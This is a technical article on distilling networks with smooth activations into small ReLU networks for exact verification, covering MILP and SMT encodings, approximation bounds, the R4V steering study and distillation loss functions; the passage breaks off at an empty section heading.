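# Distilling smooth neural networks into small ReLU networks for exact verification

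## Exact verification, smooth activations and distillation

Neural network verification mathematically proves that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing only samples the region. Given enough time, an exact verifier produces either a proof or a concrete input on which the network misbehaves. Most exact verifiers handle only networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it outputs zero when its input z is negative and passes z through unchanged when z is positive. Many networks instead use curved functions such as tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU, which most exact verifiers cannot represent without error.

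One remedy is to train a second network just for verification. In this process, called distillation, a small ReLU network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the original network (the teacher) on a large set of inputs. The verifier then works on the student, which is easier to analyse but is a different function from the teacher. Much of the subject concerns how much the two functions differ and what follows from the difference.

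### Properties and verdicts

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) define a property as a condition on a network's inputs paired with a condition on its outputs. A network f satisfies the property if, for every x in an input region X, f(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) studies classifiers for power grids. Each network reads an operating point of the grid (how much each generator produces and how much load there is) and outputs two scores, y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe". It classifies the point as safe only if y₁ > y₂. Suppose the operator knows that the grid is safe at every point within a distance ε of some reference point. The verifier must then check that y₁ > y₂ at all of those points. It can do this by minimising the margin y₁ − y₂ over the region, since a strictly positive minimum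 means that the network classifies every point there correctly.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a prototype controller for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 ReLU networks. Each network takes as input the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at more than about 950 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it, in a little under eight hours of computing.

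*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes complete, or exact, verifiers from incomplete ones. A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs that the input region can produce, while an incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set contains no bad output, the property holds. If it does contain one, the cause may be a real fault or only the looseness of the approximation, so the verifier returns "unknown". An exact verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions undecided, but it can decide more of them with more time.

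The slack can be large. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best distance certified by an over-approximating tool was less than half the true distance to the nearest misclassified input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest possible over-approximation of the common layer-by-layer kind, and it barely improved on versions that need less computation. Both results predate exact verifiers that use fast over-approximations inside an exact search. These verifiers divide the region or fix the state of a neuron, bound each part, and divide again only where the bound is inconclusive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit this design, much of which runs on graphics processors, with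 a significant gain in efficiency.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known exact verification method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

### Encoding a ReLU network exactly

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some of the variables limited to integers. The weighted sums inside a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need attention. Suppose the verifier knows that the input z of a ReLU stays between l and u over the region. Tjeng and colleagues replace y = max(0, z) by these constraints:

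- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

When a = 0, the first and third constraints together give y = 0, the second requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth has no effect because z is never below l. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints together give y = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third has no effect. The variable a therefore selects which of the function's two linear pieces applies, and the encoding is exact.

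The switch is often unnecessary. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the region and y = z, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive and y = 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign, needs a binary variable, so k unstable neurons give the solver up to 2ᵏ combinations to consider.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to watch this work. Let x range over [−1, 2], let the neurons compute y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, x − 1), and let the output be y₁ − y₂. The property is that the output stays below 1.1. The first neuron's input lies in [−1, 2] and the second's in [−2, 1], so both are unstable, and the constraints are:

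- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ 2a₁, y₁ ≤ x + (1 − a₁)
- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x − 1, y₂ ≤ a₂, y₂ ≤ x − 1 + 2(1 − a₂)

To prove the property, the verifier adds its negation, y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1.1, and checks whether any solution exists. If a₁ = 0, y₁ is zero and the output cannot be positive. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the output equals x, which is at most 1 because y₂ = 0 requires x ≤ 1. If both switches are 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. No combination reaches 1.1, so the program is infeasible and the property is proved.

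If a₁ and a₂ can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program and the method becomes an over-approximation. At x = 1, a₁ = 2/3 permits y₁ = 4/3 with y₂ = 0, so the bound on the output rises to 4/3 and the verdict becomes "unknown", although the network's real output is 1. Shrinking the input region helps both methods. On [−1, 0.5], the second neuron's input never exceeds −0.5, so y₂ = 0 and its switch is no longer needed. On [1.5, 2], both neurons are active, so the network is linear and no search is needed.

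### What makes a network expensive to verify

Unstable neurons explain verification time much better than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues checked digit classifiers against changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported these averages per image:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Rival digits ruled out in advance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
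| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, trained for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312 s |

The first two rows share an architecture, but the second took nearly forty times as long to verify. The 500-unit network in the last row was slower than one with almost a hundred times as many ReLUs. Unstable neurons don't fully explain these differences, because the slow networks also left more rival digits for the solver to exclude. Still, the pattern matters when designing a student, because a small network can be hard to verify, and training can change the verification time without changing the architecture.

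Solving time also depends on how tight the bounds l and u are. Loose bounds make some stable neurons look unstable, and each of those neurons then needs a binary variable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for the first network over all valid images instead of over the small region around each test image, the average solving time, excluding the time spent finding bounds, rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

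SMT verifiers (for satisfiability modulo theories, the search for values that satisfy a logical formula) reach the same kind of verdict by splitting cases. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and first solves only the linear constraints, using the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. If the solution breaks the ReLU relation for some pair, the algorithm adjusts one of the two variables and then corrects anything this breaks elsewhere. It splits the problem in two only after repairing the same ReLU five times, with z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a from-scratch re-implementation,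 according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the tool's second version.

Whether Reluplex or MILP is faster has depended heavily on the details. Katz and colleagues solved eight simple test queries with Reluplex, while the commercial solver Gurobi, given a MILP encoding, solved three. Tjeng and colleagues then reported a MILP verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, on a different task. The encoding probably explains part of the reversal, because the earlier comparison used one very large constant where the later one used tight values of l and u for each neuron.

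### How exact is "exact"?

"Exact" describes the encoding, not the solver's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that MILP solvers and SMT tools for neural networks compute in floating point for speed. A solver treats a constraint as satisfied if its violation is below a small tolerance. If it accepts a = δ instead of a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a lets a supposedly inactive neuron output as much as u·δ, which is one more reason to want a small u.

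Developers can reduce the risk without removing it. Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say this safeguard raises confidence but does not guarantee a sound result. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis rely on a positive minimum only if the solver has closed the gap between the best value it has found and the best value still possible. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum of 1 is 0.1 below the threshold, a margin far too large for rounding error to change the verdict. With a threshold of exactly 1, an error in the last few digits could have changed it.

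Even if the verifier's arithmetic were perfect, its proof might not hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues stress that verifiers analyze an ideal network with real-valued arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step and may add terms in a different order on different hardware. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. An "exact" proof therefore applies to the ideal network, and we can have some confidence that it carries over to the deployed one only when the property holds by a margin well above the numerical error. This is true of ReLU networks generally, including distilled students.

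### Why smooth units do not fit

Once all the binary variables in a MILP are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and their solutions form a flat-sided region. Because a MILP has finitely many binary variables, it can exactly represent only sets made of finitely many such regions. This includes the graph of a ReLU, which is two straight lines joined at zero, but not the graphs of tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU, which have no straight segments. Tjeng and colleagues therefore require every layer to be piecewise linear, and the logic behind Reluplex contains linear arithmetic and the ReLU relation but no exponential function.

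Curved activations are harder than ReLUs even to over-approximate. Salman and colleagues compare the tightest convex region around each kind of unit between its bounds. For a ReLU, this region is a triangle, which three linear constraints describe completely. For tanh, its boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the tanh curve, so a linear description has to be looser than the region itself. Some verifiers, however, accept smooth networks directly by enclosing the curves between simpler bounds.

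An older approach keeps the network but changes its activation functions. According to Katz and colleagues' summary, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise-linear approximation and gave the result to an SMT solver. When the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the original network, they refined the approximation and tried again. They could handle networks of at most 20 hidden nodes. Even a crude approximation of a sigmoid that is flat, then rises, then is flat again, like the output of the two-neuron network above, needs two ReLUs, and each additional bend needs another.

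Unit-by-unit replacement and distillation both produce a piecewise-linear network. Replacement keeps the original weights and layers and approximates each activation curve with straight pieces. One can compute the largest gap between each curve and its pieces, then propagate these gaps through the weights to bound the error of the whole network. Distillation instead trains a new network, the student, whose neurons don't correspond to those of the teacher. The designer can therefore choose the student's size freely and train it to have few unstable neurons, but the training provides no error bound.

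### Distillation and what it leaves open

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the modern form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version called model compression. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for deployment. They argued that a network's knowledge can be viewed as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn from examples. People tend to identify the knowledge with the network's weights, they wrote, which makes it hard to see how a model could change form and keep what it has learned. The teacher's outputs also carry more information than the original labels, because its probabilities for the wrong classes show which images of a 2 look more like a 3 and which look more like a 7.

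In their best-known experiment, a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the standard test set of handwritten digits. A network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's outputs. All these networks used ReLUs, so the experiment does not test distilling a smooth network into a piecewise linear one, but nothing in the idea of distillation rules this out. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes distillation as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one and does not limit either word to size. For exact verification, a network is cumbersome if it has curved activation functions or too many unstable neurons.

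Whether verifying a student is worthwhile depends partly on how much of the teacher's behaviour the student loses. Test errors are only a partial guide, because they measure accuracy on the task rather than fidelity, the closeness of the student's outputs to the teacher's. The two digit-recognition networks, with 67 and 74 test errors, might disagree on as few as 7 test images or as many as 141. Fidelity is especially doubtful where the student had no training examples. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data, it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Adjusting a single bias term cut that to 14, so the student had learned most of what it needed from the teacher's outputs on other digits, but making the adjustment required knowing where the problem was.

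If the teacher stays in service and the student is used only for verification, a proof or counterexample for the student applies to the system in use only as far as the two networks agree across the region in question. The aircraft networks, by contrast, were themselves intended for use in flight, as replacements for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. For one property, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Katz and colleagues could therefore treat it as a fault in the network and recommend retraining.

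## Choosing the size and architecture of the student

A student has to be large enough to approximate the teacher and small enough to verify. If it has too few units, no setting of its weights brings its outputs close to the teacher's, and a proof about it has little bearing on the teacher. The verifier runs out of time on a student with too many. A designer therefore fixes the largest error and the longest verification time they can accept, then looks for an architecture within both limits, although there may not be one. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the range of networks that meet both limits the "complexity sweet spot".

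The computation needed for exact verification limits the size of the student, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a drawback of complete methods. Older results show how quickly it can grow. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduced Neurify, which over-approximates a network's outputs and then splits unstable neurons until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. They tested it on several digit classifiers with two hidden layers, using 500 queries per network and a limit of one hour per query. Neurify resolved every query for a network with 48 ReLUs, but left 7% undecided for one with 100 ReLUs and 27% for one with 1,024. It resolved all 178 queries for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

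Verifiers have improved since then, but researchers still use architecture to control how hard a problem is. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) built a demanding test from variants of one seed network, changing features such as the number of layers and neurons per layer. It paired each variant with 16 properties, which produced 608 problems, and kept 90 of them.

### Following a curve with straight pieces

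The lower limit on size is easiest to see with a single tanh unit, which a ReLU network can approximate only with straight pieces. Suppose we divide an interval into pieces of width h and, on each piece, connect the curve's two endpoints with a straight line. On a piece from a to b, the gap between line and curve at a point x is at most (M/2)(x − a)(b − x), where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. The product (x − a)(b − x) is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error is at most h²M/8.

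For tanh, the second derivative has size 2t(1 − t²), where t is the absolute value of tanh(x). This is largest at t = 1/√3, which gives M = 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77. To keep the error below 0.01, h can be at most √(8 × 0.01 / 0.77) ≈ 0.32. The interval from −3 to 3 has length 6, so it takes 19 equal pieces. The same calculation for other errors gives:

| Largest error allowed | Width of each piece | Pieces on [−3, 3] |
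|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 187 |

The number of pieces grows as 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies it by about 3.2. Pieces of equal width are slightly inefficient, because tanh bends most near ±0.66 and is almost straight around zero and in its tails. Using wider pieces where the curve is straighter cuts the number from 19 to about 11, but it still grows at the same rate as ε shrinks.

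Yarotsky (2016) proves in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* that k + 1 ReLUs can exactly replace any piecewise-linear unit with k breakpoints. Our 19 pieces meet at 18 breakpoints, so they need 19 ReLUs, and a teacher with 100 tanh units would become a network of 1,900 ReLUs. This network is easier to verify than its size suggests. An input above the tenth breakpoint is also above the first nine, so the 19 ReLUs replacing a unit have only 19 possible joint states instead of 2¹⁹. If the input region is small, the value entering the unit may also cross only one or two breakpoints, which leaves most of the 19 ReLUs stable.

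A distilled student doesn't have to approximate each of the teacher's units separately, because it only has to match the teacher's final output. A hundred tanh units may combine into a function that is nearly straight over the region of interest, which a handful of ReLUs can approximate, or into one that bends more sharply than any single unit. The formula h²M/8 still applies along any straight line through the input region, with M now the largest second derivative of the teacher's output along that line.

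### Depth and the number of inputs

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one breakpoint, so the number of ReLUs has to keep pace with the number of pieces. Extra layers can break this link. Yarotsky's example is the function x² between 0 and 1. Three ReLUs are enough to build a "tooth", g₁, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output through another tooth gives g₂, which has two teeth, and each further layer doubles the number again. The square is then approximately

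x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

This approximation has 2ᵐ equal pieces and a maximum error of 1/4ᵐ⁺¹. With m = 8, 24 ReLUs produce 256 pieces and an error of about four millionths. A single hidden layer would need roughly ten times as many ReLUs to do the same.

A deep, narrow student can be slow to verify even if it has few neurons. The 24 ReLUs still produce 256 linear pieces, and in the worst case the verifier must handle all of them. Depth also loosens over-approximations because, as Wang and colleagues point out, errors introduced at individual neurons have an exponential effect on the error at the output.

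A student needs some depth to be both small and accurate. Yarotsky proves that a ReLU network with k hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2k)) units to approximate any curved function with continuous second derivatives to within ε. Networks of tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU units compute such functions. The bound is ε^(−1/2) with one hidden layer, the same rate as in the tanh example, and drops to ε^(−1/4) with two.

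The number of inputs matters much more. Yarotsky shows that a single architecture with about ε^(−d/n) weights, times a logarithmic factor, can approximate to within ε any function of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n stay within a fixed bound, and that under fairly mild assumptions it is impossible to do much better. For n = 2, ignoring the logarithm, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 1.4 with one input, 5.7 with five, and 1,024 with twenty.

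Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* that a network of width N and depth L can approximate a function with d inputs and s derivatives with an error proportional to (N·L)^(−2s/d), up to logarithmic factors in the size of the network. Doubling the width therefore reduces the error as much as doubling the depth. With five inputs and two derivatives, either one reduces the error by a factor of only about 1.7.

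For classifiers, whose output may jump at the boundary between classes, *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) derives a minimum depth that grows with the smoothness of that boundary and shrinks with the number of inputs. But it averages the error over the whole input region, so a network can meet the error target and still be badly wrong near the boundary.

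These are worst-case results about whole families of functions, and a trained teacher is not a worst case. If it has 100 tanh units, approximating each one with straight line segments gives a ReLU network whose size depends on the number of units and the accuracy required of each, not on the number of inputs. So a reasonably small student may exist even for a teacher that takes images as input. The theorems don't establish how small it can be or guarantee that training would find the right weights. In practice, designers train several students and measure them.

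### R4V: searching for a student

Shriver and colleagues automated this search in a tool called R4V, short for "refactoring for verification". In programming, refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose, because the new network is not guaranteed to compute the same function as the old one.

R4V first derives a smaller architecture from the teacher's, using three operations:

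- *Drop* removes chosen layers and adjusts the shapes of the layers that follow. It cannot remove the output layer or layers that merely rearrange data.
- *Scale* multiplies the size of a layer by a chosen factor. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron reads every output of the layer before, this changes the number of neurons. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, it changes the number of filters. Applied to the input, it shrinks the height and width of the image.
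- *Linearize* removes the shortcut from a residual block, a group of layers whose input skips ahead and is added to the group's output. Many verifiers could not handle these blocks at the time. Despite its name, the operation leaves the ReLUs in place.

R4V then trains the new architecture to match the teacher. By default it starts from the settings used to train the original network, and it can stop early once the student's error falls below a threshold.

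Shriver and colleagues recommend using binary search to find a good architecture. The developer starts with the full network, drops enough layers to halve its complexity, and measures the student's error and verification time. The next student keeps more layers if the error is too large and fewer if verification is too slow. The developer can then make finer adjustments by scaling individual layers. Shriver and colleagues also suggest trying several verifiers on several students, since an architecture that suits one verifier may not suit another.

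### The steering study

The main test used DAVE-2, a network architecture from Nvidia that computes a car's steering angle from a camera image. The teacher had 82,669 neurons and read color images of 100 × 100 pixels. Shriver and colleagues wrote ten properties, each based on one test image. Changing every pixel value by up to 2 had to leave the computed angle within 10 degrees of the angle recorded when the camera took the picture. They required a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the teacher and a definite answer on every property within three hours. They used Neurify as the verifier, and the search went as follows:

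| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error relative to teacher | Outcome for the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 82,669 | 0 | All unknown, after more than 3 hours each |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | All proved in seconds |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | All proved in under 3 hours |
| Four fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | Neurify could not process the network |
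| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | All proved in just under 3 hours each |

The last student was the best of these. Shriver and colleagues also report that Neurify was 3.6 times faster on it than on the teacher. Verifying the teacher took more than five and a half hours per property, so the student's average was probably closer to an hour and a half, with three hours for the slowest property.

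This student has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the teacher, yet ten properties that were unknown for the teacher were proved for the student. The student without two convolutional layers is even smaller, but Neurify failed to settle four of its properties. Binary search works best when verification time rises steadily with network size, which it didn't here. This is probably because the smaller student had more unstable neurons, whose number depends on training as well as architecture.

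Results for another DAVE-2 student suggest that weights matter as much as architecture. Wang and colleagues had earlier built a reduced DAVE by hand, with 10,276 ReLUs, and trained it themselves. With pixel changes of up to 2 and an allowed deviation of 30 degrees, Neurify proved 10% of their cases, found violations in 20% and left the rest undecided after an hour. Shriver and colleagues distilled the original DAVE-2 into what they describe as the same architecture. Neurify proved all ten of their properties for this student, in 41 minutes on average, even though they allowed a deviation of only 10 degrees. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because the two groups used different test images and measured the deviation differently.

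After the search, Shriver and colleagues trained more students to map the trade-off, and 3 of all 16 students met both limits. Each distillation averaged about 11 hours, so trying many architectures was slow. The best version of a student typically appeared around epoch 37 of 50. They suggest giving each candidate a small fraction of the full training at first, then continuing only with the promising ones.

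The error limit of 0.01 was also fairly loose. The teacher's mean squared error against the driver's recorded steering angles was 0.008, so a student within the limit could differ from the teacher by more than the teacher differed from the driver. Shriver and colleagues describe the limit as arbitrary, and a designer who wants to draw conclusions about the teacher would probably choose a stricter one.

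### Easy proofs on a poor imitator

The 11-neuron student is a very poor copy of the teacher, even though it did best in the study on the number of properties proved and the time taken. Its error of 0.062 is about twenty times that of the most accurate student, and a student with 161 neurons did no better.

In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained a network to steer a drone, partly on images from the same collection of driving data. Their baseline, which always answered "straight ahead", had a mean squared error of about 0.045. They tested on a different part of the data and may have scaled the angles differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an error of 0.062 is about what one would expect from a student that had learned almost nothing about when to turn.

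Such a student can pass these tests easily. For example, if a network outputs zero degrees for every image, changing the pixels has no effect on its output. It therefore satisfies the property for any image whose recorded angle is within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and the proof is trivial. If most of the test images come from straight stretches of road, the network will satisfy most of the properties. The proofs are correct, but they hold because the student, unlike the teacher, barely responds to its input.

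Distilling into a smaller network tends to smooth away some of the teacher's behavior, and a smoother function is easier to prove things about. If more proofs succeed on a student, it may be easier to analyze, or it may have lost the behavior that would have violated the property. One safeguard is to include properties that a constant output would fail, such as a requirement to steer left on one set of images and right on another. Another is to report the error of the best constant output beside each student's error.

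### Shrinking the input

The DroNet experiments show that a designer may have to shrink the student's input as well as its architecture. The teacher had more than 475,000 neurons and predicted a steering angle and a probability of collision from gray images of 200 × 200 pixels. The exact verifier Planet settled none of the properties, even with 24 hours for each. Shriver and colleagues then dropped the first convolutional and pooling layers and two of the three residual blocks, but they also had to shrink the input to 10 × 10 pixels before Planet could settle any.

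Even then, Planet settled only three of the 20 properties. It proved one in just under 20 minutes and refuted two after more than half a day each. It ran out of time or memory on the other 17. A proof about 10 × 10 images also covers different inputs from those in the original property, which affects what it can establish about the teacher.

Shriver and colleagues could keep the full-size image when they used a different verifier, ERAN. They dropped the same layers and linearized the remaining residual block. The student's relative steering error was 0.020, twice the limit they set for DAVE-2. They report eight properties as true and twelve as false, each taking roughly ten minutes. Some of the "false" verdicts may really be "unknown", because ERAN over-approximates the set of possible outputs.

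Shriver's later *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (2022) describes rules for rewriting a problem that a verifier cannot accept into a set of problems that it can. Unlike R4V, this method maps the results back to the original problem.

### Changing the activation and changing the size

A ReLU student distilled from a smooth network for exact verification differs from its teacher in form, since its units are piecewise linear, and is usually smaller. Work on distillation into other restricted forms treats these two differences separately. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) reviews students made of binary weights, decision trees or logic gates, and notes that such students are limited by the form of their representation rather than by their size.

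R4V mostly tests the effect of shrinking a network, because both of its teachers, DAVE-2 and DroNet, seem to have been largely ReLU networks already. Neurify's input format requires ReLU activations, and Neurify ran on the original DAVE-2, though it sometimes crashed. Planet supports ReLUs and max-pooling but not smooth units, and it accepted the original DroNet, which Loquercio and colleagues describe as a residual network with ReLUs. None of R4V's three operations changes an activation function. The errors in the steering study therefore show the effect of removing layers, not of replacing smooth activations with ReLUs.

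Very little published work seems to measure that second effect directly. To separate the two effects, one could distill a tanh, sigmoid, GELU or SiLU teacher into a ReLU student with the same depth and layer widths, then into progressively smaller students, and measure the error and verification time of each. The first student would show the effect of changing the activation, and the rest would show the effect of shrinking.

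There is also little recent work on choosing the architecture. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a close example, in which a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons is compressed into a small student. The larger network was trained to predict the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion, and the method computes certified bounds for comparing the two networks. But that teacher also used ReLUs. For a smooth teacher, the 1/√ε rule is a rough guide to how curvature affects the size needed, and R4V's results are a guide to how shrinking a network affects its accuracy. Designers currently have to find out by experiment how the two effects combine.

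## Training the student to imitate the teacher, and measuring what is lost

For a given architecture, how well the student imitates the teacher depends on the training inputs and on the loss function, which measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's on each input. Training lowers the average loss, so a student can do very well in training and still differ badly from its teacher on some inputs. Those inputs can affect verification because a verifier searches for the worst input in a region.

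### Loss functions for classifiers

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Let the teacher's logits for N classes be t₁, …, t_N and the student's s₁, …, s_N. The softened probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(tᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ/T) for the teacher, and qᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T) for the student.

The number T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Hinton and colleagues train the student to minimise the cross-entropy

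C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

with the same temperature for both networks, then return the student to T = 1 for use. C is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. It differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so minimising either one trains the student in the same way.

If the correct class y is known, the designer can add a label term with weight λ:

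L = (1 − λ)·T²·C + λ·(−log q_y), with q_y computed at T = 1.

The gradients of C shrink as 1/T², so without the factor T² a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher's outputs. They explain that a small student cannot match the teacher exactly, and that it helps if its errors lean toward the correct answer.

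Adding a loss term for the true labels suits a student meant to be accurate. When the student stands in for the teacher during verification, this term trains it to disagree with the teacher on inputs the teacher gets wrong, which are the faults a verifier should find. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) varied the term's weight on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a single network as teacher, the label term raised the student's accuracy but not its agreement with the teacher. With an ensemble as teacher (several networks whose probabilities are averaged), a weight of 0.1 helped slightly, and most larger weights reduced both accuracy and agreement.

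Caruana and his collaborators had earlier matched the logits instead of the probabilities, minimising ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)². Adding the same constant to every logit changes this loss but not the probabilities or the margins that a verifier checks. Unless the designer first subtracts the mean from the logits, a small student may use some of its capacity to match an offset that affects neither.

### The high-temperature limit

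At high temperatures, the softened loss turns into least squares on the logits. Its gradient with respect to one student logit is

∂C/∂sᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

When T is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, which gives

∂C/∂sᵢ ≈ (1/T) · [(1 + sᵢ/T)/(N + Σⱼ sⱼ/T) − (1 + tᵢ/T)/(N + Σⱼ tⱼ/T)]

If both sets of logits are centred, the two sums are zero and both denominators equal N. The ones cancel, leaving

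∂C/∂sᵢ ≈ (sᵢ − tᵢ)/(N·T²)

The gradient of ½(sᵢ − tᵢ)² is sᵢ − tᵢ, which matches the high-temperature gradient of the distillation loss apart from a constant factor. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) gives two conditions for the losses to coincide, a temperature tending to infinity and centred logits. Without centring, the calculation still gives the difference between the centred logits, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax.

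Suppose a teacher gives three classes the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Its centred logits are 2.57, −0.59 and −1.98. The student has found the right winner but swapped the other two classes, so its logits are 2.57, −1.98 and −0.59. A label for class 1 would lower both of the other logits and do nothing to teach their order. The teacher's probabilities raise the second and lower the third, and the temperature determines how strongly:

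| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Gradient for the third logit, times T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.64, 0.22, 0.14 | 0.64, 0.14, 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.38, 0.32, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Limit | equal | equal | 0.46 |

The teacher's probabilities at T = 1 and T = 3 come from an example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). The last entry is the difference between the two networks' third logits, 1.39, divided by the number of classes, 3. At T = 1 the student's error has almost no effect on training, but it matters for verification. Both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.95, but class 1's margin over class 3 is 4.55 in the teacher and only 3.17 in the student.

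A moderate temperature sometimes works better than a very high one. A very high temperature gives logits far below the average the same weight as the others, though the teacher's own training barely constrains them and they may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues distilled their digit classifier into students with at least 300 units in each of two layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. Students for exact verification are often closer to this smaller size. Beyond that, there seems to be no general rule. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* tried 25 combinations of temperature and teacher weight on each of 20 data sets and found no pattern that held across them.

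### Numerical outputs

A network that outputs a steering angle or a force has no softmax, and the usual loss is the mean squared error over the n training inputs:

(1/n) Σₖ ‖s(xₖ) − t(xₖ)‖²

R4V, a student-search tool by Shriver and colleagues, trains this kind of student on the teacher's outputs, without the original labels. If the network has several outputs in different units, the designer should rescale them first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the loss. Squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones, but the loss is still an average over the training set and doesn't measure errors on other inputs.

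### Where the training inputs come from

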